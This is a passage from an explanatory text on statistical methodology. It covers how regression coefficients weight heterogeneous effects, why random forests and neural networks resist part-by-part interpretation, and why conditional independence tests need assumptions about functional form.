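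$$\hat\beta = \frac{0.25 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 10}{0.25 + 0.09} \approx 2.65$$

The economist Joshua Angrist published the general result in 1998. With one yes-or-no treatment, sufficiently flexible controls and no confounding beyond them, the coefficient is a weighted average of the effects within groups. Each group's weight is proportional to its size times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the group that receives the treatment. Among groups of the same size, those in which half the people receive the treatment therefore get the most weight. A group in which everybody or nobody receives it gets no weight, however large it is.

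The coefficient of 2.65 also differs from the average effect on the trained, which is 1.67 because most of them live in Town A, and from the average effect on the untrained, which is 6.43. If the towns swapped their numbers of course places, the coefficient would rise to 7.35, even though the course's effect on each person would stay the same. The coefficient and the average effect can even have opposite signs. If the effect in Town A were −4 instead of 0, the average effect would be 3 points and the coefficient would be −0.29.

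Aronow and Samii (2016), in *Does Regression Produce Representative Estimates of Causal Effects?*, describe this as a problem of representativeness. Even if a researcher starts with a representative sample, the "effective sample" after the weighting may differ greatly from the population.

*Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018) shows that, under certain conditions, the coefficient is a weighted average of the effects on the treated and the untreated, and the smaller a group is, the more weight its effect gets. In the two towns, trained applicants are 30% of the total, but the effect on them gets 79% of the weight. Słoczyński attributes this to least squares being designed to predict actual outcomes rather than the counterfactual outcomes that a causal question is about.

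Słoczyński's main example is the National Supported Work programme, which gave work experience to disadvantaged Americans. In the original experiment, it raised participants' yearly earnings by 1,794 dollars. Economists have since tried to recover this figure by comparing participants with ordinary people from a national survey, and one such regression gives 794 dollars. When Słoczyński let the effect vary with the control variables, he obtained 796 dollars for participants, −4,996 for everyone else and −4,930 for the whole sample. The regression's 794 dollars is a weighted average of the first two effects, with 99.96% of the weight on participants, who were only 1.1% of the sample. The negative figures may be unreliable, since the model has to extrapolate from very poor participants to ordinary workers, though Słoczyński finds a loss plausible for people who would give up paid work to attend.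 Even so, a reader who took 794 dollars as the average effect over the sample would badly misread what the regression estimates.

As a rule of thumb, the coefficient is close to the average effect when the treated and untreated groups are about the same size, and close to the effect on the treated when very few people are treated. Słoczyński applied this rule to 37 regression estimates from evaluations of labour-market programmes, in which 17.7% of people were treated on average. Under this rule, the expected difference between the coefficient and the average effect was, on average, 64.6% of the difference between the effects on the treated and the untreated.

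The regression's weights have some merit. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) shows that when the outcome is equally variable everywhere, these weights give the average that can be estimated most precisely from the data. They also correspond to a policy that slightly raises everybody's odds of treatment by the same factor. A researcher might well choose this average on purpose, but most who report it don't know that they have chosen it.

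### Several treatments in one regression

With one treatment, the weights are at least never negative, so if the course helps people in both towns, the coefficient is positive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when a regression includes several treatments, because each treatment's coefficient then generally includes some of the other treatments' effects. They call this contamination bias.

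The 2021 version of *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* has an example with two equally large schools that assign pupils at random to a small class, a regular class with a teaching aide, or a regular class without one:

| | Small class | Aide | Regular | Effect of small class | Effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| School 2 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

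In this example, small classes have no effect on any pupil, but their coefficient is −0.47 in a regression of test scores on the two treatments and the school. The regression estimates a single aide effect for all schools, so the school coefficient includes part of the aides' effect in School 2. Pupils in small classes are nearly all at School 2 and have no aide. They score lower than the school coefficient would predict, which makes the coefficient for small classes negative.

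How often this matters depends on how much the assignment shares vary. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed Project STAR, an experiment that assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to these same three conditions. Small classes raised kindergarten scores by 5.3 percentile points, and contamination accounted for less than 0.2 points of that. The effects differed greatly between schools, but the shares varied only moderately and were only weakly related to the effects. Across nine published studies, they found no evidence of contamination in any of the six experiments and substantial contamination in two of the three observational studies, which compared outcomes between racial groups. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the theory, since the probabilities varied much more in the observational studies. One remedy is to compare one treatment at a time with the control group.

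### The model's mechanism and nature's

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, made a more general complaint in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He recalls a well-known study of whether a university paid its female faculty less than its male faculty. Using data from all the personnel files, the analyst regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, such as the number of papers and the quality of the journals. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objects that the analyst concentrated on the model and neglected the problem, including whether the data could answer the question and whether salaries followed anything like a linear equation. He argues that the conclusions researchers draw from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

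Checking a model's fit, the usual answer to this problem, can fail to detect nonlinearity. When Breiman simulated a regression problem with seven variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject linearity until the curvature was extreme. He adds that several models may pass such checks and still support different conclusions, an idea he developed under the name "Rashomon".

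Even a perfect fit would not have settled the salary question. If discrimination also makes it harder for women to publish in good journals, journal quality is a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of discrimination's effect from the gender coefficient. If the data omit a factor that raises salaries and differs between men and women for reasons other than discrimination, the coefficient also includes that factor's effect. Breiman's preferred algorithms would have both problems.

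Breiman names the statistician David Freedman as one of the few published critics of this kind of modelling. In *As Others See Us* (1987), Freedman criticized a published path model of schooling and social mobility. He objected that researchers adopt the causal assumptions behind such models without giving reasons, and then treat the output as a discovery. Bollen and Pearl differ from Freedman mainly in how often they expect researchers to have good grounds for these assumptions.

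*Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991) presents the physician John Snow's work on cholera as an alternative to regression. In the 1850s two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London. One had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage and the other had not. Neighbours with much the same lives therefore drank different water, often without knowing which company supplied it. Snow went from door to door to find out which company served each house where someone had died. There were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses with the dirtier water and 37 per 10,000 with the cleaner. Snow needed no regression because he had put the work into finding a fair comparison. Few theories can be tested with one this good, so Freedman's advice is hard to follow, but he is right that the weakness lies in the comparison. Snow's conclusion is credible because of how households came to get their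 water, and a more flexible equation would not have made up for a poor comparison.

### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Researchers who fit a regression must choose controls, a functional form and a sample, and others could reasonably choose differently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much such choices affect the results. They gave 61 analysts in 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored skin tone from photographs. The teams chose their own methods, commented on each other's plans and could then revise their analyses.

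The estimated odds ratios, which compare players with very dark and very light skin, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor peer ratings of their analyses explained much of the spread.

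The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* points out that no team found a significant negative relationship, so the results conflict less than their range suggests. Noncollapsibility probably explains little of the spread, because red cards are rare.

But the question was ambiguous. It could be about the plain difference in red cards, which calls for no controls, or about discrimination, meaning a difference between players who behave alike on the pitch. An analyst who wants to isolate discrimination should control for a player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls, but not for goals scored, because a player who has been sent off can't score. Teams that read the question differently were estimating different quantities, so there was no reason to expect their estimates to agree. When analysts settle on the discrimination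 question and choose controls to suit it, hundreds of specifications give a much narrower range of results. Silberzahn and colleagues state that the data did not allow anyone to identify causal relations, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that referees discriminate.

### Choosing the quantity before the model

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined without reference to any fitted model. In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), the sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart argue that researchers should first state what they would compare for each individual, such as the test score with and without the course, and over which population they want the average. They should then defend the assumptions that connect this quantity to the data, and choose an estimation method last. In the two towns, a researcher who wants the average effect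 over all applicants would estimate the effect in each town separately, then average the results, 0 and 10, weighted by the towns' sizes. This gives 5, which is not the value of any single coefficient in the original regression.

Stating the estimand first also weakens the case for linear models. Lundberg, Brand and Jeon (2022), in *Researcher reasoning meets computational capacity*, consider social scientists' comfort with "interpretable" coefficients often misplaced. If the causal assumptions hold, any prediction method can provide an equally interpretable number. The researcher predicts everyone's outcome, adds one to the supposed cause, predicts again, and averages the differences. The method still has to be able to represent the differences that matter. Applied to the additive regression for the two towns, this procedure returns 2.65 again. Applied to a model that lets the effect differ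 between towns, it returns 5. (With flexible learners, the estimate and its standard error need further care, which double machine learning is meant to provide.)

Freedman preferred a good research design, but critics complain that estimates from designs such as instrumental variables and regression discontinuity are too local to be of general use. Instrumental variables use an outside influence that pushes some people into treatment, and they estimate the effect only for the people whose treatment it changes. A regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as a pass mark, and its estimate applies only to people near the cutoff. In a summary of their article, *Effect estimates are almost always “local.” So what?* (2015), Aronow and Samii compare these designs with ordinary regression, whose estimates are also local, though less visibly. Regression estimates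 are therefore not automatically more general, so generality can't be assumed to make up for regression's weaker protection against confounding.

A researcher can also keep the regression and claim less for it. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, reply to Breiman that researchers can fit a line without believing that the true relationship is linear. The coefficients describe the best linear approximation to that relationship, whatever its shape. This reading is defensible, but it makes the coefficient depend on who is in the sample. If the outcome is the square of skill, and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line has a slope of 2. In a sample with skill spread evenly between 2 and 4, the slope is 6, although the same curve holds for everyone. Bonvini and colleagues also argue that algorithms don't protect researchers from false causal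 readings, since a variable's importance in a random forest is as easy to mistake for an effect as a coefficient is.

Theories in the social sciences seldom specify an estimand. "Training raises test scores" could refer to the average effect over all applicants, over those who were trained, or over those to whom the regression gives the most weight. If the theory implies that the effect is positive for everyone, any average with non-negative weights can test it, and the one that can be estimated most precisely is a sensible choice. Predictions about size are more demanding because the estimate can depend on the weights. Two researchers who ran the same course in the same two towns, but distributed the places differently, could report effects of 2.65 and 7.35 and conclude that one had failed to replicate the other.

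## Why can a random forest or a neural network not be read part by part?

In the two-town example, the regression gave training a coefficient of 2.65. Nobody had wanted to estimate the quantity it measured, but a critic could work out what that quantity was. A fitted flexible learner usually contains no such number, and what it contains instead varies from one learner to the next.

### Neighbours and trees

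The four imaginary applicants were Ana (untrained, 4 points of skill, 10.00 dollars an hour), Ben (untrained, 6 points, 13.00), Carla (trained, 6 points, 13.50) and Dev (trained, 8 points, 16.50). From their wages, the regression estimated 1.50 dollars per point of skill and 0.50 for the course. The nearest-neighbour method, with a single neighbour, copies the wage of the most similar applicant. For an untrained applicant, it predicts 10.00 dollars at 4.5 points of skill, 13.00 at 5.5 and still 13.00 at 6.5. The first extra point adds 3.00 dollars and the second adds nothing, and the method stores no slope that would explain either figure.

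The analyst chooses how many neighbours to use and how to measure similarity, but these choices are not claims about wages. They can even make the predictions depend on the units. If similarity means straight-line distance, with training coded as 0 or 1, the nearest neighbour of an untrained applicant with 7.5 points is Dev, who took the course, so the predicted wage is 16.50. If the office records skill in tens of points, 7.5 becomes 0.75, the nearest neighbour is Ben, and the prediction drops to 13.00. In a regression, the same change would multiply the skill coefficient by ten and leave every prediction unchanged.

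A single decision tree is easier to read. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, show a small one that predicts home values from the American Housing Survey. One path, for homes of certain types with fewer than 1.5 bathrooms and fewer than 4.5 rooms, ends in a predicted log value of 9.2. They point out that the tree is equivalent to a linear function in which each endpoint has a coefficient multiplied by several yes-or-no variables. But the 9.2 describes only one kind of home, and the tree has no single number for bathrooms because the difference an extra bathroom makes to the prediction depends on the path.

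The splits also change with the sample. If a resample of the four applicants leaves out Dev, the best first split is at 5 points of skill, which separates Ana from the better-paid Ben and Carla. If it leaves out Ana, the best first split is at 7 and separates Dev from the others. A random forest consists of trees grown on such resamples, and the housing forest that Mullainathan and Spiess fitted has 700 trees. A researcher testing the theory that skill raises pay only above some threshold would find hundreds of thresholds in a forest, each following different earlier splits.

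A forest doesn't have a useful slope either. In *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026) modelled whether people applied for a loan, using a South African field experiment in which a lender randomised the interest rates it offered to 40,507 people. Their economic model has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, which describes how quickly applications fall as the rate rises. The forest is an average of step functions, so its slope is zero at almost every rate, and its prediction stays constant beyond the highest rate in the data. Taken literally, the lender could keep raising the rate without losing customers, and the most profitable price would be infinite. Farrell and colleagues note that the reason for rejecting this implausible result comes from economics.

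### Weights that count only in combination

A neural network looks more promising, since it multiplies its inputs by weights, much as a regression does. The smallest possible network is enough to show the difference. It has one input $x$ and one hidden unit, which multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$ and applies the function ReLU. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then multiplies the result by a second weight $v$:

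$$f(x) = v \cdot \text{ReLU}(wx)$$

Now compare three such networks:

$$3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x), \qquad 1\cdot\text{ReLU}(6x), \qquad 6\cdot\text{ReLU}(x)$$

All three networks give $6x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. They are the same function, so no data set, however large, could distinguish between them. More generally, $v\cdot\text{ReLU}(wx) = vw\cdot\text{ReLU}(x)$ whenever $w$ is positive, so the data determine the product $vw$ but not $v$ or $w$ separately. A hypothesis that the first weight exceeds 5 would be true of the second network and false of the other two. Nor does the sign of a single weight show whether raising $x$ raises or lowers the output. With $w=2$, raising a positive $x$ raises the output if $v=3$, lowers it if $v=-3$ and does nothing if $v=0$.

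The mediation model also multiplied two numbers, $a$ and $b$, but the data determined both because the office had measured skill. The data can't do this for the tiny network's weights because nobody measures its hidden unit. Researchers who model unmeasured constructs have the same difficulty and usually settle it by convention, for example by setting one coefficient to 1. Setting $w$ to 1 would work for the tiny network too, and $v=6$ would then be the slope for positive $x$. In a larger network, the weights can still vary after the scale is fixed. For example, ten hidden units in a layer can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function, so the seventh unit in one network has no natural counterpart in another that started training from different random weights.

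### Elementwise representation

Random forests and neural networks lack what *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls elementwise representation. A model has this property if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon. Researchers normally build it in by choosing a few variables, allowing only simple relations between them, and either finding a meaning for any element that lacks one or removing that element. They can then extend the model while keeping most of it.

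Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the property with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who has real data from Portuguese schools. Laura wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills, and regresses students' grades in mathematics on their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. The fitted equation is

$$\hat{Y} = 10.46 + 0.77x$$

where $x$ is the distance from the average Portuguese grade. A student with an average grade in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each additional point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% interval 0.63 to 0.91). Both numbers describe something about students, provided that a straight line is a reasonable description. Neither is causal, since diligent students may simply do well in both subjects.

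Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the available information about the students. The mean squared error on students left out of the training falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from about 4 grade points to about 3. But the network has no equivalent of the 0.77, because whether a large weight in the first layer raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on the other weights.

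The network's gain in accuracy is partly due to its extra inputs, such as the students' age and their parents' education. The regression had only one input, and a linear regression with the same inputs as the network might have closed much of the gap. Freiesleben and colleagues say that they have simplified the example heavily and do not claim that it needs machine learning, so it is better evidence for what Laura loses by using the network than for what she gains.

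A linear form does not guarantee elementwise representation either, as the 2.65 for the two towns shows. A linear equation has a parameter that could stand for something, but researchers still have to argue that it does.

### What training for prediction leaves open

The lasso shows that the trouble is not only one of form. It is a linear regression that looks for coefficients $\beta_j$ that make

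$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

as small as possible. The first sum is the usual squared error. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes many of them to exactly zero, and the analyst chooses the penalty $\lambda$ so that the model predicts well on new data. Each coefficient still belongs to a named variable, so the result looks like a list of the variables that matter.

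Mullainathan and Spiess tested whether such a list is stable. They randomly divided 51,808 homes into ten parts and fitted a lasso to each part to predict the log value of a home from about 150 characteristics. They used the same penalty $\lambda$ for every part, so it could not cause differences between the lists. Each model left out more than half the variables, but the omitted variables differed from model to model, with few stable patterns. The models nonetheless predicted about equally well.

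Characteristics of a home are correlated, which makes the lasso's choice among them unstable. If the number of rooms and the floor area, measured on a common scale, were always equal, coefficients of 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3 would give identical predictions and identical penalties. In real data the two are only similar, and small chance differences between samples determine which one the lasso keeps. Ordinary regression has trouble with correlated variables too, but readers can see the problem in its large standard errors. A lasso coefficient of zero comes without a usual standard error and is easy to mistake for a finding that the variable is irrelevant. Dropping one variable can also bias the remaining coefficients, much as an unmeasured confounder would.

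The lasso selects the right variables when only a few truly matter and the irrelevant ones are at most weakly related to them. Mullainathan and Spiess consider these conditions unrealistic for the housing data, and they would be just as hard to defend for most questionnaires. Different models can predict equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, and the squared error does not distinguish between them. More flexible learners can fit more such models.

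### A network that predicts orbits

Someone might still hope that extremely accurate prediction requires the right theory. Planetary motion is a good test, because physicists know the answer. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that grows with the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the two bodies and falls with the square of the distance $r$ between them:

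$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions in solar systems it had not seen ($R^2 > 0.9999$). The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If the network had already learned something like Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy.

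The network predicted the forces poorly. To see what law its predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For five different samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the details of these five probably mean little. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time, so the failure came from the network's predictions rather than the search for a formula.

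The study examined how the network adapts to a new task, so it is only indirect evidence of what the original weights contained. A second experiment suggests an explanation. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had retained about as much of the board as they needed for the original task. Similarly, a network that predicts purchases need not separate trust from satisfaction if the two lead to the same predictions, even if the distinction is important to the theory.

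### Matching parts of a network to concepts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network performs. They accept that an individual weight means little, but argue that larger or better-chosen parts of the network can correspond to concepts.

Freiesleben and colleagues think this is unlikely to restore elementwise representation, and they call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise". They cite a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Changing a unit that seems to represent a concept often fails to change the prediction in the expected way. Some training methods also discourage specialised units. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

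That argument is strongest against single units, and the main methods now look for something else:

- **Sparse autoencoders** assume that a concept may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many units. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network, trained to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large collection.
- **Circuit analysis** looks for a small set of units and connections that together perform a recognisable step. Researchers switch parts off or alter them and watch how the output changes.
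- **Causal abstraction** starts from a simple causal model of the computation. The researcher matches each variable in it to a part of the network, copies the activity of that part from one input to another, and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) make this hopeful kind of reply to the orbit study in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that the original network had little chance of finding the force law because of how its input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting values, so the network began with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these values had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute the accurate distances it needs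 to apply an inverse-square law.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on raw coordinates, with some noise added to past positions so that the networks became robust to their own errors. They then searched the networks' internal activity with linear probes, which are regressions that try to predict a known quantity, such as force, from the activity of the units. The result depended on how many past positions the network could use:

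| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short-memory network was close to Newton's approach and the long-memory network to Kepler's. A little algebra makes this plausible. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_i$$

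where $a_i$ is the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network that receives only $r_i$ and $r_{i-1}$ has to supply the last term, so accurate prediction more or less requires it to compute the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. That turned out to predict better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. The network closer to Newton's theory was therefore the less accurate one.

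This is good evidence that a network can contain a recognisable theoretical quantity. The task was easier than the original one, with a single planet at a time and a fixed gravitational constant instead of varying masses. Liu and colleagues also got the result by restricting the network in a way that suits Newtonian mechanics, and they could find force with their probes only because they knew to look for it. The last point matters less when researchers are testing a theory, since the theory specifies what to look for.

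### Whether such a reading is unique

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the quantity the probe finds. A researcher who tested the long-memory network only for force would have found an $R^2$ of about 0.9 and might have concluded that the network was Newtonian, although the ellipse fits its activity better. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the world can be predicted from the same activity, a probe cannot show which one the network relies on. They cite earlier work on Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers described the board by colour or by whose turn it was.

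Experiments on the network's parts are more informative, but they may not single out one account either. Suppose a network predicts a wage as $a + b$, where $a$ depends only on skill and $b$ only on experience. One account of the network uses the variables $a$ and $b$, and another uses $p = a + b$ and $q = a - b$, with the wage equal to $p$. If a researcher replaces $a$ with its value for another applicant, the output changes as the first account predicts. It also changes as the second account predicts when the researcher replaces $p$ in the same way and leaves $q$ alone. The experiments are therefore equally consistent with both accounts. The first is more natural because its variables match skill and experience, but this preference comes from a theory of wages.

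Sparse autoencoders narrow the choice by favouring descriptions that use few directions at a time. Many use a penalty on absolute values, as the lasso does, so correlated concepts would probably cause similar instability. Even an accurate description of a network may contain no theory. Vafa and colleagues mention analyses of the inner workings of two transformers, one trained on Othello and the other on mathematics, that found collections of separate heuristics rather than a coherent model.

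Researchers can also build a readable part into the network from the start. Farrell and colleagues do this for loan demand. The last hidden layer of their network outputs an intercept and a slope for each kind of customer, and these two numbers enter the economists' usual demand equation. The slope has a meaning because of its role in that equation, but the weights in the earlier layers remain as unreadable as in any other network.

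### Causes in the network and causes in the world

Even a complete and unique account of a network would describe only how the network produces its predictions. When a researcher changes the activity of some units and the output changes, this shows that the units affect the network's output, but it does not show that what they represent affects the outcome in the world.

When motivated applicants volunteered for the course, unmeasured motivation raised the regression coefficient to 5.50 dollars, although the true effect was 3.50. A network that predicts well from the same records will reproduce the 5.50, and a perfect analysis of its circuits would find that switching the training input from 0 to 1 adds that much to the predicted wage. That is a correct causal statement about the network, but it overstates the effect of training by two dollars, just as the readable regression coefficient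 does.

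## Why does a test need assumptions about the form of a relationship?

Even researchers who don't care how a model works must assume something about how the variables depend on each other if they want to test a single hypothesis, such as whether training is related to wages among equally skilled people. Without such an assumption, no test can be both reliable and useful.

### Independence as a prediction

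Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, among people with the same $Z$, knowing $X$ doesn't help predict $Y$. In symbols, $p(x,y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$, or $X \perp Y \mid Z$ for short.

Causal theories imply many such independences. If training affects wages only through skill, and skill and wages have no other common causes, then training and wages are independent given skill. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) calls these independences the most basic constraint a causal diagram places on observational data, and recommends checking them before using the diagram to estimate anything.

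The claim that a treatment has no effect is also of this kind. Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2026), in *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, consider a yes-or-no treatment that people with any value of $Z$ may or may not receive, with no confounders beyond $Z$. Under these conditions, the treatment leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged at every value of $Z$ if and only if treatment and outcome are independent given $Z$.

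A false rejection of independence can therefore make a researcher believe in an effect that doesn't exist, or abandon a true theory about how an effect comes about. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that even a correct finding of independence doesn't show whether $Z$ is a mediator or a confounder.

### A valid test with no power

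A test is a rule for deciding from the data whether to reject a hypothesis, here conditional independence. Its size is the highest probability of rejection across all populations where the hypothesis is true. A test is valid at the 5% level if its size is at most 5%. Its power is the probability of rejection in a particular population where the hypothesis is false. A test that ignores the data and rejects whenever a twenty-sided die shows a 1 is valid, but its power is only 5%.

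When $Z$ takes only a few values, useful tests are easy to construct. If $Z$ is the town where an applicant lives, the researcher can shuffle the values of $X$ among the people of each town many times and see how strong an association between $X$ and $Y$ arises by chance. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains that when $Z$ is continuous, however, the data contain only one pair of $X$ and $Y$ for each value of $Z$, so the researcher has to assume that people with similar values of $Z$ are comparable.

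Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. If a test has size at most $\alpha$ over all continuous distributions in which $X \perp Y \mid Z$, then its power is at most $\alpha$ against every continuous distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability $\alpha$. This holds at any sample size, even if $X$ and $Y$ are yes-or-no variables, as long as $Z$ is continuous.

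The proof relies on hiding $X$ inside $Z$. Suppose a test rejects independence 80% of the time in some population where $X$ and $Y$ really are dependent given $Z$. Take a person with $Z = 6.48$ and $X = 73$, and write the digits of $X$ far to the right in $Z$, which becomes 6.480000000073. After the same change for everyone, the data look practically the same, so the test still rejects about 80% of the time. But the new $Z$ reveals $X$ completely. Among people with the same new $Z$, knowing $X$ adds nothing, so independence is now true and the test's size is at least about 80%. (Shah and Peters need further steps to keep the distributions continuous and to deal with tests that inspect distant digits.)

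An earlier, related result comes from Bahadur and Savage (1956), *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, which showed that without restrictions on the distribution there is no useful valid test of whether a population's mean is zero. Take a population with a mean of 5 and give one person in a billion a value of about minus five billion. The mean is now roughly zero, but a sample of a thousand will almost certainly look the same as before. Researchers still routinely test means because they are willing to rule out such populations.

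Researchers can rule out hidden digits just as reasonably. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) shows that testing becomes possible once they exclude distributions of $X$ and $Y$ that change sharply when $Z$ changes slightly. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists other restrictions researchers use, including a parametric model and a limit on the shape of the relationship. For example, *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) replaces linearity with the assumption that $X$ tends to rise with $Z$. In the training study, this would mean that more skilled applicants are more likely to have taken the course. Anyone who believes the course raises skill would already expect this.

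A test can also avoid these assumptions if the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known. Suppose an employment office allocates training places by a lottery whose odds depend on age. The office knows each applicant's chance of getting a place, so it can test whether the course affects wages without assuming anything about how wages vary with age. But the lottery doesn't help it test whether training works only through skill. That test requires the chance that someone with a given skill was trained, which depends on how much the course improves skill, and the office doesn't know that.

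### How much data flexibility costs

Smoothness makes testing possible in principle, but the researcher still has to learn from data how $X$ and $Y$ depend on $Z$. With a parametric model of the correct form, the squared error of the estimated relationship falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression*, give the rate when researchers assume only that a function of $d$ variables has bounded second derivatives, which roughly means that its slopes don't change abruptly:

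$$n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

No method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions. The exponents translate into sample sizes as follows:

| Assumption | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parametric model | $n^{-1}$ | 2 times | 10 times |
| Smooth function of 1 variable | $n^{-4/5}$ | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| Smooth function of 5 variables | $n^{-4/9}$ | 4.8 times | 178 times |
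| Smooth function of 10 variables | $n^{-2/7}$ | 11 times | 3,162 times |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. It arises because people who are similar in many respects are rare. Suppose an analyst wants to average the outcomes of the 1% of a sample most similar to a given person, and people are spread evenly over the range of each variable. With one variable, that 1% occupies 1% of the range. With ten variables, a cube that contains 1% of the people has to cover 63% of the range of every variable, so the people in it have little in common.

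Flexible learners often predict well with far more than ten variables. Tibshirani and Wasserman presume that this is because the true functions have more structure than the worst case. Researchers can also assume structure, such as an additive model, in which each variable contributes its own curve and the curves add up. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) lists additivity among the assumptions that restore the convergence rates of low-dimensional problems. An additive model of ten variables can thus be learned about as fast as a curve in one variable, without assuming that the curves are straight.

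### A false positive from a straight line

Researchers usually choose a much stronger restriction. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are jointly normal, then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ exactly when the coefficient of $X$ is zero in a linear regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $Z$. The ordinary test of that coefficient is then valid and powerful. Averin and colleagues surveyed seven software libraries for learning causal diagrams from data and found a linear test of this kind in all of them. Such a test is the default in most applications with continuous data.

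But the equivalence depends on the form being right. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable and let

$$X = Z^2 + e_1, \qquad Y = Z^2 + e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 1. For instance, $Z$ could be a person's position between the political left and right, $X$ interest in politics, and $Y$ time spent arguing online, if both are highest at the extremes. $X$ has no effect on $Y$, and the researcher has measured the only confounder. Yet $Z$ has no linear relationship with $X$ or $Y$, since $Cov(Z, Z^2) = E(Z^3) = 0$, so including it in a linear regression removes none of the confounding. The variance of $Z^2$ is 2, and the coefficient of $X$ is therefore

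$$\frac{Cov(X,Y)}{Var(X)} = \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

With 100 people, the usual standard error is about 0.075, so the coefficient is some nine standard errors from zero.

The same result holds when the curve does not turn around in the middle of the data. If the mean of $Z$ is 10 instead of 0, the curve rises over practically the whole sample and a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in $X$, but the coefficient is still exactly 2/3. The line fits the straight part of the relationship, and the small bend it misses is common to $X$ and $Y$.

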